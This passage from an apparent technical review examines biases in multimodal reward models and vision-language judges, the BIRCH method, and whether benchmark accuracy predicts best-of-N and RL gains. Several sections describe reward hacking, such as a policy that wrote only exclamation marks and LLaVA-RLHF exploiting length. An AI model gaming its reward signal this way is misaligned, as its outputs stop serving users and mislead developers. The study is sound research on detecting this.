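| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 29.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 33.3 |

GPT-4o's bias is 85.3 − 26.3, or 59.0 points. Removing the image lowered its accuracy by one point. On VL-RewardBench, the accuracy of the six judges tested this way fell by between 1.9 and 4.0 points.

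People preferred the more informative answer in 68 percent of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, so a rule that always picks that answer would be slightly more accurate than any of the eight judges in the study. When Zou and colleagues balanced the data so that people preferred the more informative answer in only half of the pairs, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55 percent.

A bias of zero may be too strict a standard. When a judge can't tell which answer is accurate, picking the more informative one is a good choice, so some bias would remain even if the judge used the picture as well as it could. Removing the picture increased the bias by up to 18.6 points, so the judges did make some use of it. But Zou and colleagues also show cases in which a model answered the question correctly when asked directly, then chose the answer that contradicted its own. These are selected examples, so they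 don't show how often the errors come from poor judging rather than poor vision.

Length explains part of the bias. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answers without adding information, then kept the pairs that ended up within five words of each other in length. On these pairs, the bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points with GPT-4o as the judge and from 40.6 to 33.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the remaining bias could come from the padding, which may have made the shorter answers repetitive and given judges another reason to reject them.

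### How BIRCH reduces the bias

Zou and colleagues first had the judge answer the question itself and use its answer as a reference. This reduced GPT-4o's bias to 48.9 points but lowered its accuracy slightly, to 65.1 percent, because the model began to reject correct details that were missing from the reference.

Their own method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the candidate answers in three steps:

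1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects what is wrong and removes claims the image doesn't support. For the motorcycle photograph, it would replace the woman with a statement that nobody is riding.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor, which should be as detailed as the candidates.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

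| Judge | Accuracy, before and after | When people preferred the less informative answer | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 75.8 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 → 73.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 40.6 → 31.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 → 75.1 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 52.9 → 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 → 71.2 | 33.3 → 46.2 | 47.1 → 36.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 → 63.1 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 29.5 → 27.5 |

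BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight judges and both tests. With it, the four stronger judges in the table beat the rule of always picking the more informative answer. But when the more informative answer was the worse one, even the best of these judges was right only about half the time. BIRCH can fail because the anchor keeps an error, as when the judge left "5.2 million" uncorrected beside the right figure of 5,200 million. It can also fail when the anchor is right but the judge still picks the more detailed answer. The extra step roughly doubled the time per comparison, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

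### Black images and unrelated images

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 vision-language models grade single answers from 1 to 10, then changed part of the input and had them grade the same answers again. If a grade falls from 9 to 5, it has lost 4 of the 8 points it could lose, or 50 percent. The table gives the average loss for six judges, where higher is better:

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
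|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 34% | 62% | 100% |
| o3 | 28% | 34% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8% | 21% | 99% |

All six judges detected when the question didn't match the answer, but four often missed a mismatched image. An unrelated image is a fairer test than a black one, because a judge might treat a black image as a loading error and grade the answer on plausibility. The large differences between judges suggest that neglecting the image is a fault of particular models that better training can reduce.

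These grades don't directly measure ranking accuracy, because a judge could lower both answers' grades when the image is removed and still rank them in the same order. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests ranking more directly, with a comparison in which one answer makes false claims about the image but its reasoning still reads well. Existing judges reliably rejected such an answer only when its reasoning was damaged as well.

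A judge can also favor a response because of its position in the prompt, and repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't expose this bias. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) cites studies that found substantial position bias in judges whose verdicts were highly consistent. With generated images, features of the image itself can also mislead a judge, and the same paper cites work in which eight kinds of visual manipulation could raise judges' scores.

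### Which checks expose a shortcut?

If a reward model stays accurate on pairs of nearly equal length, a preference for long or short answers can't explain its accuracy, though other text cues can. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced their test sets so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, their text-only models lost only a little accuracy.

A reward model can still use length to rank captions when winners and losers have the same average length. Suppose half the captions describe animals and half describe buildings. Among animal captions, 80 percent of winners and 20 percent of losers are long, and among building captions the percentages are reversed. Average length is then the same for winners and losers overall, but a model can raise its accuracy by favouring long captions of animals and short captions of buildings.

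Changing one fact in a caption, such as making a red fence blue, largely rules out length, author and style as explanations for a correct ranking. The test also needs edits that keep the caption true, to check that the model isn't just detecting the edit. When Li and colleagues ranked captions by the probability the backbone gave them, the original ranked above a true edit 91 percent of the time, so success on false edits alone would have been misleading.

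Even a model that passes both tests may not be able to rank real answers, which differ in many ways at once. The heads in this study could detect a damaged copy of a caption but couldn't identify the most truthful of 16 real captions.

Removing or swapping the image can help test whether a reward model uses it. Accuracy without the image shows how well the model ranks responses from the text alone. Accuracy may drop only slightly even if the model uses the image, since the text and the image may point to the same answer. A large drop doesn't prove that the model uses the image well, because a missing image may be unlike anything in its training data.

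A stricter version uses two photographs with the same question and the same two answers, where each answer is right for one photograph. For example, one photograph could show a parked motorcycle and the other a woman riding one. A scalar model that scores answers separately and ignores the image will rank the answers the same way both times, so its accuracy can't exceed 50 percent, whatever text cues it has learned. This test doesn't rule out visual shortcuts, such as associating a busy road with a rider.

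**Scores by category.** Scoring each category separately shows results that an average hides, such as the 99.8 and 18.7 percent in the bias category. It doesn't show the cause, which in that case was found by measuring how scores varied with length. It also helps to report what simple rules would score in each category, such as always picking the longer answer or always picking "unclear". If a reward model does no better than the best of these rules, its score is no evidence that it checks answers against the picture.

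## Does higher accuracy make a reward model more useful?

Developers measure pairwise accuracy because they hope a more accurate reward model will choose better answers in best-of-N selection and train better policies.

A simple calculation supports the hope under ideal conditions. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, then

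pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and best-of-N selection gains ρ times as much quality as a perfect choice would. The table gives that gain in standard deviations of the policy's answer quality:

| Pairwise accuracy | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 |

By this calculation, each extra point of accuracy improves the reward model's choice of answer. The calculation assumes that the test pairs come from the same policy and prompts as the answers being chosen among, and that the model's errors are random. Public tests rarely meet the first condition, and shortcuts such as a preference for longer answers break the second.

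### Evidence that accuracy predicts better choices

Li, Wei and colleagues tested six generative judges on VL-RewardBench and in best-of-eight selection. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images from many academic subjects. Each judge compared the answers in pairs and chose one of the eight. When GPT-4o was the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7 to 52.5 percent. Across the judges, VL-RewardBench accuracy correlated with the gain on MMMU-Pro at 0.946 for Qwen2-VL's answers and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision's.

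Six judges are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The standard 95 percent confidence intervals are about 0.58 to 0.99 for the first result and 0.40 to 0.99 for the second. Both correlations come from the same judges, so the second adds little independent support. Some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs also come from MMMU-Pro, which makes the two measurements more alike than a benchmark and a new application would be. General ability could explain much of the correlation, because a judge that can solve a question itself only has to find the answer that matches its own.

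*ViLBench* (2025) used seven vision-language models as reward models on five tests, including MMMU-Pro. Using these models to select answers consistently beat greedy decoding, in which the policy writes one answer using its most likely token at each step. But when the models graded individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers, a model's strength on ordinary tasks had almost no correlation with its usefulness as a reward model.

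How well accuracy predicts usefulness also depends on the test pairs. When Li, Wen and colleagues reweighted their training pairs to discourage text shortcuts, accuracy rose on unfamiliar datasets but fell slightly on familiar ones. They then had reward models choose among 64 answers from InternVL2-8B on three tests of open-ended questions, with GPT-4o grading the choices. The models trained on reweighted pairs produced larger gains on all three tests, so in this study accuracy on unfamiliar data was the better guide to which training method was more useful.

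Yang and colleagues say that RewardBench 2, which tests text-only reward models, uses harder human data than the original RewardBench and that its scores correlate more strongly with downstream use. That is encouraging for benchmark design, but it doesn't show that the same link holds for answers about images.

### A high correlation can hide small differences

Li, Wei and colleagues measured accuracies from 28 to 67 percent for general models on VL-RewardBench. A developer usually wants to choose between reward models only a few points apart, and a correlation measured over such a wide range is much less useful for that choice.

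Suppose each point of accuracy adds 0.4 points to the best-of-N result, and other differences between reward models add random variation with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the reward models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between accuracy and the best-of-N result is 0.95. If their accuracies have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation falls to 0.37, even though each extra point of accuracy helps just as much. A benchmark can therefore separate weak reward models from strong ones and still be a poor way to choose among the strong ones.

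### Similar accuracy, different choices

Li and colleagues trained two linear heads on altered captions, the first on errors that CLIP could detect and the second on errors it missed. The heads were almost equally accurate on Multimodal RewardBench, but the first scored 6.4 points higher on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. That gap is almost three times its standard error, even without a paired comparison, which would be more precise.

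This gap is in pairwise accuracy, and the best-of-16 results are closer to actual use. Captions selected with the head trained on errors CLIP could detect had a hallucination rate 3.8 points lower than those selected with a head on an 8-billion-parameter backbone. But for question answering, the answers selected with the first head were 2.9 points less accurate.

Li and colleagues also tested selection on 500 hard questions about photographs, which a Claude model had written. Two Qwen3-VL policies each gave 16 answers per question. The table shows the percentage of correct choices:

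| Method of choosing | VL-RewardBench accuracy | Answers from 2B policy | Answers from 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Most common answer | – | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Probability given by the untrained 2B backbone | 56.9 | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| Linear head on the 2B backbone | 67.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Linear head on the 8B backbone | 68.2 | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect choice | – | 94.0 | 88.4 |

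The larger head did better with the 2-billion-parameter policy and the smaller head did better with the 8-billion-parameter one, so no single ranking of the heads could predict both results. Training the smaller head raised its VL-RewardBench accuracy 11 points above the untrained backbone's, but its lead in choosing the larger policy's answers was only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

The larger policy's answers often agreed even when they were wrong. On average, 85 percent of its 16 answers to a question agreed, and the most common answer was wrong on about a third of the questions. A reward model could help in those cases by choosing a less common answer. On MathVista and MMMU, where agreement was a better sign of correctness, taking the most common answer beat the linear head by 1.4 to 3.8 points. How much a reward model helps therefore depends partly on the policy's mistakes,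 which a benchmark of other models' answers can't measure.

These results don't overturn the correlation that Li, Wei and colleagues found. The two heads are only 0.3 points apart on VL-RewardBench, although the larger one leads by several points on the informative categories of Multimodal RewardBench. Li and colleagues also ran each selection method only once. Their results are evidence against relying on small benchmark differences, but they don't count against preferring an 80 percent accurate model to one that barely beats guessing.

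### Retraining on the policy's own errors

In most benchmark pairs, the answers differ by an error that annotators could identify. In best-of-N selection, the reward model has to choose among answers from one policy, and these often share a style and many mistakes.

Li and colleagues measured the difficulty by adding captions with one deliberate error to groups of 16 real captions. Their reward models nearly always scored the original above its altered copy, but the gap was only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the group's scores. Other differences between real captions could easily outweigh a false detail such as a rider on a parked motorcycle.

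They then retrained the head on a 2-billion-parameter backbone using the policies' own answers. A program checked each answer and paired correct answers with wrong ones for the same prompt, producing 3,462 pairs. It checked answers to questions against the answer key, and captions with CHAIR, a measure that compares the objects in a caption with the objects labelled in the photograph.

The table shows the percentage of chosen captions that mention an object that isn't in the photograph, so lower is better. The photographs come from COCO, a collection of labelled images.

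| Prompts and policy | Greedy answer, no selection | 8B head trained on altered captions | 2B head retrained on policy errors | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 2B policy | 34.6 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 6.6 |
| COCO, 8B policy | 37.4 | 40.0 | 33.2 | 9.0 |
| Second COCO set, 2B policy | 36.2 | 39.6 | 29.4 | 5.6 |
| Second COCO set, 8B policy | 40.2 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 9.4 |

The retrained head lowered the rate by 5.1 points on average, with a 95 percent interval from 3.1 to 7.1. The head with the higher benchmark score raised it slightly in every row. Retraining reduced the 2-billion-parameter head's accuracy from 67.9 to 61.5 percent on VL-RewardBench, and from 76.9 to about 69 percent on hallucination pairs. A developer who relied on VL-RewardBench would therefore have rejected the head that chose better captions.

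Li and colleagues trained the head on pairs from the same groups of candidates they used to measure the improvement. When they left out every pair from the second COCO set, the head still reduced hallucination on that set by 4.1 points (interval 1.1 to 6.9), which is the better estimate for new prompts.

The training labels and the test result both came from CHAIR. The head may have learned to prefer captions that name fewer of the objects CHAIR checks, without getting better at detecting wrong colours, numbers or actions. Li and colleagues claim only that the chosen captions mention fewer absent objects, and say that a separate measure would be needed to show that the captions are more accurate overall. Human comparisons would also show whether the chosen captions had become less informative.

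Improving how well a reward model selects answers doesn't always lower its benchmark accuracy. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, retraining an existing head on 2,400 pairs raised VL-RewardBench accuracy from 68.0 to 69.0 percent. About 70 percent of the retraining pairs concerned correct answers to questions, so the mixture differed greatly from VL-RewardBench's. On Multimodal RewardBench 2's reasoning task, the head's accuracy rose from 53.3 to 53.9 percent. Training on a mixture of public comparisons and the policy's errors might preserve both selection and benchmark accuracy, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

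The same approach helped with generated images. Li and colleagues trained a head on 3,000 pairs of images from the generator Qwen-Image, each with one image that passed an object detector's checks and one that failed. Using the head to choose among 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts raised the share that passed by 5.4 percentage points over random selection. The interval runs from 0.5 to 10.3 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A head trained only on altered captions did 6.5 points worse than random selection.

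### Does better selection make better training data?

The retrained head's advantage in selection did not clearly carry over to policy training. Li and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model during training. They compared three sets of pairs made from the policy's own answers:

| Training pairs | Captions mentioning an absent object | Absent objects among all objects mentioned | Average caption length |
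|---|---|---|---|
| None, original policy | 44.6% | 8.3% | 245 words |
| Chosen by the 8B head trained on altered captions | 39.0% | 7.9% | 228 words |
| Checked by the program | 41.4% | 7.3% | 242 words |
| Random order | 41.2% | 8.2% | 245 words |

The pairs chosen by the head gave the best result in the first column, but they also shortened the captions by 7 percent, and shorter captions have fewer chances for mistakes. The checked pairs gave the best result when Li and colleagues counted errors as a share of all objects mentioned, but that set was also larger than the other two. Even random labels reduced the measure in the first column by 3.4 points, so some of the improvement came from the training procedure rather than from information about which answer was better.

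### How over-optimisation defeats an accurate reward model

Choosing the answer with the highest score also favours answers whose scores are too high. In the ideal calculation above, the scoring errors of a reward model with 75 percent pairwise accuracy vary as much as the answers' true quality. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then scores 2.5 units above average, but its quality is only 1.25 units above average, so half of the apparent gain is error.

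In this example, quality still rises as N grows. Over-optimisation occurs when raising the score further stops improving the answers or makes them worse. Reward hacking is often the cause, and it can begin with a fault so rare that it hardly affects pairwise accuracy.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is nonsense that receives a very high score. Such answers appear in about 0.2 percent of random pairs, so they can reduce pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The chance that a group contains at least one of them is 1.6 percent for 16 answers and 6.2 percent for 64.

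Reinforcement learning can make a nonsense answer much more common if the reward model scores it too highly. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the nonsense answer scores 5 points higher than every other answer and β is 0.5, its relative weight grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If it originally appeared once in 1,000 times, it would now appear 96 percent of the time. A larger β would reduce this effect, but it would also limit improvements from correct scores.

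### Longer answers in LLaVA-RLHF

In LLaVA-RLHF, the policy exploited the reward model by writing longer answers. The results that Sun and colleagues report for a 7-billion-parameter policy separate the effect of a larger reward model from that of extra information:

| Training of the policy | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 |
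| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model with facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 13-billion-parameter one raised the conversation score by 5.6 points but did not improve the hallucination score. GPT-4 graded both tests. The larger reward model apparently helped the policy write answers that GPT-4 rated more highly, without making them more faithful to the pictures.

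The last row uses what Sun and colleagues call factual augmentation. They added five human-written captions of the image to the reward model's input, or three written explanations if the question came from the A-OKVQA dataset. The reward model received this text when it learned from the preference pairs and when it scored the policy's answers. If the captions say that a motorcycle is parked with nobody on it, the reward model can detect an invented rider by comparing the answer with the captions. The policy receives only the image and the question, so users don't have to supply captions.

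The penalties were for long answers, measured in tokens, and for wrong answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Even with both the facts and the penalties, the average score rose only from 1.8 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 6. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2, each average over the 96 questions would have a standard error of about 0.2.

The method reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The trained model's full answer about the motorcycle is about 80 words long. After noting that the motorcycle is parked, it discusses the possible gender of the rider and the harm of making assumptions. The reference answer just says that nobody is riding it. Sun and colleagues warn that MMHal-Bench has the opposite weakness, because short or evasive answers can score well on it. They recommend using it together with LLaVA-Bench.

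### Joint and separate scores in reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B with GRPO on 50,000 open-ended prompts, sampling four answers to each. They compared two reward models, one that scored the four answers together and one that scored them separately.

| Test | Before training | With joint scores | With separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision, win rate | 54.6 | 60.2 | 55.8 |
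| LLaVA-Bench | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| MMHal-Bench | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

The joint model raised the WildVision win rate by 5.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the separate model, and the policy kept its performance on 24 standard tests. This is the most direct multimodal evidence that a change in the reward model can improve a trained policy. But the two training runs differed in other ways. The separate-scoring result is the most stable of four attempts:

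| Scores | Weights trained in the policy | Learning rate | Weight of the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | All except the vision encoder | 0.00001 | 0.05 | WildVision rose to 60.2 |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | WildVision rose to 55.8 |
| Separate | LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Policy wrote only exclamation marks |
| Separate | Full fine-tuning | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1% |
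| Separate | Full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | 0.5 | Hallucination rate 38.5%, WildVision fell to 53.4 |

The exclamation marks are a clear case of reward hacking. A benchmark made of ordinary answers would probably not include such an output, so it would be a poor test of how the reward model scores one.

None of the separate-scoring runs used the joint run's learning rate and penalty. The joint run's penalty weight was 2.5 times that of the two runs that failed badly, which may have helped keep it stable. Yang and colleagues attribute the joint run's advantage to direct comparison between answers. That may be part of the reason, but GRPO already compares separate scores by subtracting the group's average.

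Accuracy could also account for the gain. Yang and colleagues found that the joint version of the Molmo2-4B reward model was much more accurate on reward benchmarks than the separate version. The policy result is therefore consistent with the idea that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from accuracy, joint scoring or the training settings.

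### Why equal accuracy can give unequal training

Pairwise accuracy ignores the distance between two scores, but that distance affects training. Suppose a policy describes a motorcycle correctly half the time and invents a rider the other half. One reward model scores the correct answer 1.2 and the invented one 0.4, and another scores them 0.41 and 0.40. Both models rank the pair correctly and so get the same accuracy on it, although the first model's gap is 80 times as large.

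If p is the probability of the correct answer, a small increase in the policy's preference for it raises the average reward at a rate of

p(1 − p) × (r_correct − r_wrong)

The rate is 0.2 with the first reward model and 0.0025 with the second, so the second gives a training signal one eightieth as strong. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight 0.1, the ideal policy would almost always give the correct answer under the first model, but under the second the probability of a correct answer would rise only from 50 to about 52 percent.

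A reward model's usefulness in training depends on how much its scores vary across the answers that the current policy writes. A reward model can accurately separate good and bad answers from other models in a benchmark but give nearly identical scores to everything this policy writes, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Some versions of GRPO divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This removes a simple difference in scale, but it can also turn tiny, meaningless differences between answers into a strong signal.

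High variance in a reward model's scores is useful only when it reflects real differences in quality, because a model that scores long answers much higher than short ones also produces widely spread scores. For text models, Li and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that policies trained toward reward models of similar accuracy can perform quite differently.

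### Testing the reward model on the policy it will score

The evidence is consistent with using benchmark accuracy to make a shortlist. A large lead on several relevant tests is a good reason to try a reward model first. If models are only a few points apart, developers need to compare them on answers generated by their own policy.

For best-of-N selection, a test could work as follows:

1. Take several hundred prompts that resemble what users will ask, and keep them out of all training.
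2. Sample 16 answers to each from the policy, with the settings it will have in use.
3. Have each shortlisted reward model choose one answer. Also record a random choice, the greedy answer, the shortest and longest answers and, for questions with short answers, the most common one.
4. Where two methods choose different answers, show both to people in random order without saying which method chose which.

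The simple methods show whether the reward model earns its cost. If its choices are no better than the longest answers, a program that counts words would do as well. For questions with an answer key, developers can also calculate how much of the possible improvement the reward model achieved:

(accuracy of its choices − accuracy of random choices) / (accuracy of perfect choices − accuracy of random choices)

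For the 8-billion-parameter policy on the hard questions, the smaller linear head scored 77.6, closing 54 percent of the gap between 64.8 and 88.4. The larger head closed 39 percent of the gap, and choosing the most common answer closed 8 percent.

The number of human comparisons needed depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. If people prefer one reward model's choices 60 percent of the time, about 190 comparisons give an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. Detecting a 55 percent preference with the same probability takes about 780. At the 30 cents per label that Sun and colleagues paid, the two sets of comparisons would cost about $57 and $234. Only prompts on which the two reward models choose different answers count toward these totals.

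Repeating the selection with 4, 16 and 64 answers can reveal over-optimisation. If the chosen answers' scores keep rising but people stop preferring them to those chosen from smaller groups, the extra score comes from the reward model's errors.

A good best-of-N result doesn't guarantee stable reinforcement learning, because training can make some answers common that were very rare under the original policy. Developers can compare reward models in short training runs with the same starting policy, learning rate and penalty, preferably using more than one random seed. People should regularly compare the new policy's answers with the original policy's during training, because reward can also rise when the policy is exploiting the reward model.

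Developers can also test the reward model on pairs of answers from the trained policy. If it ranked 75 percent of pairs correctly before the policy was trained but only 60 percent of the new pairs, its scores are less reliable for the answers the policy now produces. The developer can return to an earlier version of the policy, or add comparisons of the new answers to the reward model's training data and keep a separate set for the next test.
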